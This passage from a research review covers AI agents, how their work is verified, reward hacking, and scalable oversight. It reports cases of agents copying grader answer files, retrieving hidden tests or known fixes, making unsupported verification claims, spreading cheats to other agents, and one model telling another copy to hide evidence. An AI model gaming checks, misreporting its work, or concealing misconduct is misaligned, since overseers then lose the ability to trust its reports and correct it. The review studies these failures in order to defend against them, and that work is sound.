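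Their first theorem concerns the information that the agent's objective $\hat r$ must contain about the designer's true preferences $r^*$ to avoid catastrophe. Measured in bits, it is at least

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \geq\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $v$ is slightly above the average true value that the agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary objective. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$ are. For each outcome, a capable agent has some best chance of bringing it about, averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome and also supply about $1/p$ alternatives, because any particular outcome will probably be out of reach.

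If the safety threshold is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01, the distance is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is very little data. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 300 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But under their formula, if one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes about seven bits, however long its full description is. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to reach.

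The theorem also requires the values of different outcomes to be independent, which people's preferences aren't. Under this assumption, an agent that learns one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that all have the same value, with $p$ now the chance of reaching any member of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are equally attainable in every environment. Normally a group is easier to reach than any one of its members. For example, an agent that can't keep the lights on by repairing a power line may be able to do so by rerouting the power.

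A third theorem, called *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation give a better result than an uninformed agent would, however little information the designer can convey. This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured when they optimised against a learned judge. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to the original or by stopping training early, but the theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation to allow.

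Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. That may be true, but the theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximises the objective perfectly. An agent that has learned useful habits in training may do neither, so the theorem describes a limit that agents might approach rather than what the next model will do.

### A slow failure, and an economist's objection

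Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies the idea to a whole society. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him decide whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds.

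In the first part of Christiano's scenario, companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Each measure keeps improving, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence and do well on whatever standard people apply, because doing well brings them more influence. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together, and people lose control.

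The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists have studied agency problems extensively and have not found that smarter agents make them worse, other things equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in those models are usually modest. Other factors make delegation harder, such as noisier results, easier coordination among agents, and more room for agents to hide what they do. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune, where it isn't obvious that a more capable adviser would leave the child worse off.

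Hanson accepts that losses would grow as agents do more, but expects the benefits to grow roughly in proportion. The principal can therefore be better off even if the gap widens. If an agent produces work worth $100 and wastes $10 of it through poor alignment with the principal's goals, the principal gets $90. If its successor produces $1,000 and wastes $200, the waste doubles as a share of output, but the principal gets $800.

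The economic literature is weaker evidence about very capable AI, however, because its models nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They don't cover a principal who doesn't realise that the grid agent can edit the simulator. The models also rarely make the principal less rational than the agent, and they mostly assume that someone can enforce the contract. Their results often change when the details of the job change. The models can't show whether an AI agent will find a harmful action its principal never considered.

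Christiano also doesn't think the scenario requires unusually large losses on each job. People might become richer in absolute terms while AI systems gradually gained influence through ordinary agency problems. The serious harm would come later, if those systems used that influence against people. Agency theory can help estimate how much an agent gains from a job, but it doesn't cover what the agent later does with those gains. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that delegation will stop being worthwhile than against the claim that people could eventually lose control.

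### Jobs of the same difficulty

The evidence from jobs of fixed difficulty doesn't show that more capable agents always hack more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs that had both an honest solution and possible shortcuts. In one job, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file containing the answers and copied them.

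The models completed between 76% and 89% of the jobs, but the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero to 13.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and o3 completed 87.9%, yet Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard jobs and o3 used them in 11.8% of its runs. Training seems to matter more than ability here. Thaman compared models from four companies, and at each company the models trained more heavily for reasoning with reinforcement learning used exploits more often, though these models also differed in other ways.

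On the database and the other *SpecBench* tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. They used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as a rough measure of ability. The gap between visible and held-out scores also includes honest failures to make features work together, so it may shrink because an agent has become a better programmer, even if it is no less willing to cheat.

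More recent models show a less regular pattern. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had exploited or misrepresented something, had done so knowingly, and had done it to affect the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro:

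| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Most recent model in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These are shares of the tasks that the compared models passed, not of all attempts. Luo and colleagues also counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was one, which raises the rate when a model has more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being a violation, three attempts would produce at least one 49% of the time.

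The latest models also passed slightly fewer tasks, partly because a model that no longer exploits a task may fail it. The drop in passes explains little of the fall in the rate. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a rate of 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1.

A bigger uncertainty is that Luo and colleagues didn't make sure every model had the same access to a project's stored history or to the internet. Most of the fall came from fewer agents copying solutions from that history, so some of the rise and fall may come from the test setup. The pattern was weaker on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The rate there rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but it was slightly higher for Fable 5.1 (3%) than for Fable 5 (1.5%).

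How often a model hacks can depend more on the test than on the model. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), four models hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the instructions and tests contradict each other. The same models hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another programming benchmark.

A principal can also reduce reward hacking through instructions, without changing the agent. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested eight models with a policy against hacking and a channel for reporting defects in the task. Together, these cut the average hacking rate from 23.6% to 5.3%. The rate fell to zero for six of the models, and the two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining hacks. The channel gives an agent that finds a broken test an alternative to cheating on it.

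### The jobs people actually delegate

Harder jobs seem to produce more hacking. Thaman made the same jobs harder by adding data, tightening limits and including misleading files, but left the available exploits unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 steps to 23. All 13 models hacked more often, with the rate rising from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increases for the models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all the models is clear.

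Thaman also linked jobs into chains, so that later steps needed the results of earlier ones. Exploits rose sharply when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see, so the agent could no longer confirm that its work would pass. Thaman suggests that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive.

The *SpecBench* tasks range from a 1,500-line program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21). Some large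 programs divide neatly into parts, and some small ones have features that interact in difficult ways.

This growth could cancel the benefit of a better agent. If a new agent's 90th-percentile gap is 10 points smaller than its predecessor's on programs of every size, but the principal gives it programs about 2.3 times as large, the estimated gap is the same as before. Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the gap either. The worst gaps persisted and often grew as the agents kept revising their programs.

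In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested eight recent models on 20 problems from three large software projects: Linux, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked the internet so the models couldn't find the official fixes. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models usually started with honest work and began searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the computer. More models tended to search when the problems were harder. Gui found no attempts on two easy problems, one of which was correcting a malformed email address.

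Gui measured difficulty by how much rewards varied across repeated attempts, which picks out problems at the edge of what models can solve. A problem that models failed on every attempt would show no variation, so the result doesn't show what happens on impossible work. Gui also didn't test GPT models. Some searches of the computer may have been ordinary engineering.

Opus 4.8, the Claude model in Gui's study, made almost no attempts, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the problem. That conclusion seems too strong, because Cursor's audit found the same model retrieving known fixes, and Fable 5 had a high violation rate in the audit by Luo and colleagues. Gui used different problems, left no answers to find, and counted routine browsing of a project's full history as honest. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate in Gui's study.

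*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also found more hacking on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how long models took to solve them. But larger inputs don't always make a task harder. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 70.7% when the dataset had 100 rows to 47.9% when it had 100,000. More data may have made honest methods work better, leaving less to gain from a shortcut. That would fit Thaman's explanation that hacking depends on how hard the honest work is compared with the exploit.

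### Whether anyone notices

Failing to notice hacking can also make an agent look far more capable than it is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had tried to uncover hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

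| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimates vary so much partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A few undetected hacks on those tasks could greatly change the result.

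METR was somewhat reassured that it could see the cheating. OpenAI had monitored the model's internal use, avoided training it to hide its reasoning, and told METR about misconduct it had found, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR thinks developer practices like these would probably also reveal more serious problems. But it warned that if a later model showed much less misconduct, that could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

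That warning makes the low rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra harder to interpret. Concealment seems unlikely for the most common exploit, reading a fix from a project's history, because an agent normally has to run a command to do so and Luo and colleagues had records of the agents' commands. They found 84 such violations for GPT-5.6 Sol across the five benchmarks and one for GPT-6 Astra. Either the newer model looked for answers less often or the setup gave it less opportunity.

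Other kinds of hacking leave less evidence. In Thaman's study, 28% of exploits came without a stated reason, so a monitor that looked only for stated reasons would miss them. In one case Luo and colleagues examined, an agent retrieved only the introduction to a list of artworks and then claimed to have verified a particular entry. They judged that the agent hadn't earned its pass, but they didn't count a violation because they couldn't show that it had made the claim to exploit the grader. If newer agents shifted from obvious copying to unsupported claims like this, the violation rate could fall without the work improving as much.

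The auditors also make mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on the exact category for 31. The AI judges gave the same answer on all 31, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be around 9%, and cases that two people agree on are probably easier than average.

Principals can reduce hacking without catching every instance. Thaman restricted access to the grader's files, made the checks stricter and varied the intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, with almost no change in how many jobs the agents completed. But blocking a known exploit doesn't necessarily stop agents from reaching the same information another way. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden test and confirmed that the old method no longer worked. In new attempts, one agent in seven found another copy of the test elsewhere on the system.

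After they removed that copy, none of the new attempts reached the hidden test. A principal would need to repeat this kind of trial with each new agent, because a more capable one may find routes that its predecessor missed. Of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 alone exploited 25 and Opus 4.7 alone exploited one.

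## What changes when agents outnumber the people who check them

Even a principal that can judge an agent's work well may not have time to judge all of it. In May 2026, Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase. By September, it was merging more than 30,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). If people had kept reviewing 2,500 changes a day, they would have covered about 8% of September's changes.

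The 8% is rough because it compares an average with a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The same amount of review would cover 15% of 17,000 changes. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much there is to check, because agents may split their work into smaller pieces. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much merged code at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

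Volume matters even when checks are very good. Suppose one change in 10,000 has a serious fault that the checks miss. The chance that at least one gets through in a day is 22% with 2,500 changes and 95% with 30,000.

### Moving the reading to machines

By March 2026, Anthropic was already short of reviewers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which it published that month, says that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that reviewers only skimmed many changes. The company built a reviewer out of several AI agents, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. People still decided whether to approve each change.

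By October, the team that makes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had dropped that rule for some changes. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the new process. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. It runs the tests, and then a second agent, without the first one's context, reads the change. Once the change is formally proposed, more agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each bug is real. A separate review covers security. A program then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

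The team also releases changes gradually and can switch new features off quickly. Both practices limit the harm from a false pass, so fewer checks are worth doing. This works for a broken menu but not for leaked customer data, which the team cannot take back.

Between June and September, the team's merged changes more than doubled, and the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. If those figures were exactly double and 40%, the team would still have undone a fifth more changes than before. The lower share is encouraging, but Anthropic also released several stronger models during those months, so the code itself may have improved. The share also excludes changes whose faults nobody had noticed.

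Results elsewhere are mixed. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI took over most of the coding, and that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. At Trellis (2026), a small software team, output rose 55% while review comments rose only 19%. Trellis concludes that the review burden fell relative to output, which may be right, but reviewers who read less carefully would also leave fewer comments per unit of code.

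### Two costs that fall at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the problem to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people.) In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked.

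Comparing the two costs for each task gives four zones. The examples here are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: converting files to a published format | Runaway Risk Zone: writing long reports on open research questions |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: bringing up a child |

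Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs with higher stakes, more of their work falls into the Runaway Risk Zone.

The *verifiable share* is the part of agents' work that people have time to check. Suppose a firm's agents finish 1,000 jobs a month, each job takes half an hour to check, and the staff have 100 hours for checking. They can check 200 jobs, or 20%. If the agents' output rises to 4,000 jobs, the share falls to 5%. To keep it at 20%, the staff would have to check each job in seven and a half minutes.

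According to Catalini and colleagues, the amount of work people can verify strictly caps the value the economy gets from agents. This is too strong, because unchecked work can be valuable too. If a good job is worth $100 and 95% of jobs are good, accepting them all unchecked is worthwhile unless a bad one costs more than $1,900. The cap makes most sense for work whose failures are expensive, or whose failure rate nobody knows.

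A firm may also accept too much unchecked work because other people bear some of the losses, as in the earlier example, where bad reports cost a firm's customers $2,000 each. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. The work meets every measured standard but not the unmeasured intent, so output appears to grow while hidden faults accumulate. Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms liable for the harm, which would also create a market for insuring agents' work. Insurers can price losses that are frequent and quickly noticed, but they would have more trouble with a rare disaster or a fault that takes ten years to appear.

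### Whether checking stays tied to human time

The theory applies even if the cost of checking falls, as long as it falls more slowly than the cost of producing work. Suppose agents' output doubles every year and the amount people can check grows by 50% a year. The share of output that people can check then falls by a quarter each year, and after five years it is 24% of what it was. If checking capacity also doubled every year, the share would stay constant. Catalini and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so the model doesn't establish how fast either cost is falling.

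Some checks already need very little human time per job. A proof checker such as Lean or an AI reviewer can run all night. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code team's changes went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An AI reviewer may, however, miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code. People also still have to decide what such checks should look for, but they can often decide once for a whole category of work. If an expert spends 100 hours writing tests for a file format and agents then write 10,000 programs that use it, the expert's time comes to 36 seconds per program.

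A research question that comes up only once offers no such saving. So the assumption that checking depends on human time is most plausible for unusual, hard-to-specify work and least plausible for repeated work with a clear standard.

Measuring how often agents fail also takes less time than catching every failure. If 5% of changes are bad, a random sample of 500 gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point, whether the agents made 2,500 changes or 30,000. But the sample would contain only about 25 bad changes, leaving about 100 undetected in the smaller batch and about 1,475 in the larger one.

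### Where future checkers come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. If agents take over junior staff's routine tasks, fewer people will become experts who can check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the *Missing Junior Loop*. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, of whom 50 retire each year, and trains 50 replacements. If it cuts junior posts by 60%, it will train only 20 a year and have 700 experts left after ten years. Each employer saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but the shortage affects the whole profession.

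The experts may also help to replace themselves, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the *Codifier's Curse*. Experts write down what they know, and companies use it to train AI systems to do the same work. The open-source developers who wrote grading criteria for Cognition, for example, turned their own judgement into something a machine could apply. But the same criteria also let other people check more work with less expertise. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to speed up training by giving beginners realistic practice, which could offset some of the missing experience.

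In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that organisations sometimes assign tasks to people even when an agent could do them more efficiently, so that people keep up their skills. The researchers worry that people who step in only for emergencies and unusual cases will lack the experience to handle them.

Wang says code review has two purposes, finding faults and helping reviewers learn how the program works. But Anthropic says nobody on the Claude Code team has the whole program in mind, InfoQ reports. The person who approves a risky change may therefore know only the part of the program that it directly affects.

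### When skipping the check becomes normal

One person's decision to skip a check can also affect what colleagues do. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models people who adjust their habits as they use AI. Someone who finds errors trusts it less, while someone who gets acceptable answers often enough keeps the same habit. Hila then considers what happens across a population if people act separately, copy those around them, or follow an institution's standards.

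Hila argues that without communication or institutional standards, people can end up in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose ten analysts each add an AI-written report to a shared library every month. Checking a report takes its author three hours. The errors in an unchecked report waste an average of one hour for each of the ten analysts, including the author. An analyst who skips the check saves three hours and loses one, gaining two hours whatever the others do. If all ten skip it, each saves three hours but loses ten, a net loss of seven hours.

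Copying can turn a few lapses into a habit. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose the first of ten analysts skips checks regardless, the second skips after seeing one person do so, the third after seeing two, and so on. All ten end up skipping. But if the second analyst needs to see two people skip instead of one, only the first skips. Two offices with almost identical staff can therefore end up with opposite habits.

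Hila calls the resulting state *lock-in*. In the example, an analyst who goes back to checking spends three hours to save one, and still suffers from everyone else's errors. A penalty of more than two hours for each skipped check would remove the advantage of skipping. Hila expects these habits to be stable, though a serious enough failure could change them.

A shared habit of skipping checks isn't always harmful. If each analyst lost only 0.2 hours to an unchecked report, the ten together would lose two hours by skipping a three-hour check, so they would be right to skip it. Hila's argument is about cases where most of the harm falls on others.

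The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often such habits form. Some indirect evidence comes from Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), which analysed 77,949 merged changes from 261 software projects. It found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the projects it could compare over time, that share was flat before early 2022 and had since risen by 8.5 percentage points. Reviewers asked for revisions on one change in 23, and 509 approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the code.

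These figures don't prove that people copied each other's lapses, because changes had also become longer and a reviewer may read carefully without writing anything. Reviewsaur also sells a product meant to make reviewers understand what they approve. But its results are consistent with the view of Salesforce engineers that the main risk of AI-generated code at scale is reduced scrutiny rather than uniformly poor code.

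Competition can lead companies to skip checks, just as shared habits can lead colleagues to skip them, because a supplier that skips an expensive check can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend *safety floors*, which are verification steps that nobody may skip for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions or handling health data.

### Chains of delegation

Agents also delegate to other agents. A user might ask an assistant to plan a trip, and the assistant might pass the flights to a booking agent, which asks another agent to compare prices. Each handover can lose part of what the user wanted. If each handover preserves the intent 95% of the time, and nobody recovers what is lost, the intent survives ten handovers about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and twenty about 36%.

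This arithmetic assumes that the losses are independent and that later agents never correct them. Suppose instead that each agent receiving a distorted request has a 20% chance of restoring the original meaning, perhaps by noticing something odd and asking. The chance that the intent is intact then never falls below 80%, however long the chain is.

Checks along the chain help more. If someone checks each handover and catches and corrects 80% of the losses, each handover preserves the intent 99% of the time. A chain of ten handovers then preserves it about 90% of the time, and a chain of twenty about 82%.

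A single check at the end can do nearly as well on a short chain. Suppose it also catches 80% of failures, and the agents restart the whole chain whenever it finds one. About 88% of the accepted work is faithful to the original request after ten handovers, and 74% after twenty. A single check means less checking, but it rejects about a third of the ten-step results and half of the twenty-step ones, so agents have to repeat much more work.

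An intermediate check is useful only if the checker knows what the user originally asked for. Suppose the user wants the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon, but the assistant asks the booking agent for the cheapest flight. The booking agent can correctly confirm that its subcontractor found the cheapest flight and still return a nonrefundable ticket. Passing the original request along with each task would let later agents notice the omission, but it would also give more agents access to any private information in the request.

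Tomašev and colleagues think the danger grows when agents obey any instruction that doesn't break a fixed rule, because each agent can then pass a small misunderstanding to the next without questioning it. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a person, but only when the stakes or the uncertainty justify it. People who get too many questions may start approving everything.

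They also propose designing work around the available checks, an approach they call *contract-first decomposition*. An agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the task is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the agent splits it until each piece can be checked, for example with a unit test or a formal proof. This should make faults in the pieces easier to find, but somebody still has to check how the pieces fit together, as with the database. And a subjective task, such as designing an attractive logo, may never split into pieces with objective standards.

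When agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A may have no contract with C and no way to observe C. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, B has to verify C's work and send A a signed record of the check. A then checks B's own work and that record. If C's mistake harms A, B is responsible to A and can seek compensation from C.

A signature shows who vouched for the work, not whether they examined it properly. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose having a trusted third party certify B's methods of checking. A then doesn't have to inspect C, but someone has to inspect B. Responsibility also requires someone who can pay, usually the company behind the agent.

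In a very long chain, a user can't reasonably trace every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. They also want each agent to pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. An agent that compares flight prices, for instance, shouldn't be able to pay for a ticket. The paper doesn't test these design proposals in a working system.

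### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can influence each other without any delegation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and main analysis fixed in advance. The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in each round of an experiment.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent was honest if it reported the fault or submitted a correct program that failed, and it cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

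In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Another experiment traced this increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

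Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. At those rates, if one member of a team of 16 had a cheat accepted and the other 15 saw it, about 14 of them would cheat instead of fewer than one. Keeping wrongly accepted work out of a shared record therefore prevents much more harm than that one piece of work would do by itself.

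The 94% and 4% may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because these records came from live teammates, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others. A later experiment controlled how many cheats each record contained. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, rose from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. The effect is still large, but its size depends on the model and how much it already cheats.

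Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. An accepted cheat may affect other agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. Rejecting it weakens the suggestion but leaves the method available to copy.

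Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent could remember the old one. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no code carried an "accepted" label. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference doesn't measure influence alone, because agents in a network where cheating was already common were more likely to have a cheating neighbour. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the other, all 3,055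 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheater does not always start a spread.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the cheat was already labelled "accepted" there. With one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

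### From these experiments to working systems

Vaid's strongest results come from experiments that changed one feature of the record at a time, so they are good evidence that seeing a cheat can cause an agent to cheat. They also show that this can happen in already released models without further training. They don't show how often it happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems that no honest program could pass. Agents on ordinary jobs usually have an honest way to succeed, so they have less reason to copy a cheat.

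The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats from a teammate's code.

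Cheating can also start and spread without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents proving theorems in Lean. One discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the proof, and the platform automatically added it to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found it. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

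This resembles the spread in Vaid's teams, but one case isn't enough to tell whether other agents influenced the cheating or it would have happened anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same difficulty about an incident in which agents found suggestions for cheating on a message board. They probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may only have encouraged them.

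Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to warn the others before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, because other agents couldn't learn the method from them, but Vaid leaves testing this to future experiments.

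## Using AI systems to help with the checking

When agents produce more work than people can read, the principal can have other AI systems do some of the checking. A person who would never find a bug in 10,000 lines of code can often confirm one that somebody else points out, by running the program on the input that triggers it. Methods of scalable oversight all use AI to replace a judgement that is too hard for the overseer with a smaller one that the overseer can make, and each method works only under certain assumptions.

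### Critics that point out flaws

In the simplest method, a second model, the *critic*, lists faults in the work, and an overseer, either a person or another model, decides which are real. This assumes that the critic can find faults the overseer would miss, and that the overseer can tell real faults from invented ones.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained as critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than people working alone. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, though a person and a model working together reported fewer of these than the model alone.

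*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In one version, called *consultancy*, the strong model argued for its own answer unopposed. In the other, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

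The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially since the critic helped in the pairings with the most capable models. But if a principal has some work whose quality it already knows, it can test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before relying on the critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

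A critic can also be good at finding one kind of fault and poor at finding another. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes, and the best AI reviewer reproduced 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict, but the AI reviewers also tended to comment on different things than people did. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of AI comments.

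An AI's findings can be right even when they match poorly with those of human reviewers. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents searched for bugs in real projects, and most of the bugs they reported were valid even though maintainers had not fixed them. About 11% of the bugs people found appeared only in a particular environment, compared with under 1% of those the agents found. Agents and people therefore seem more useful together than as replacements for each other.

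### Debate before a judge

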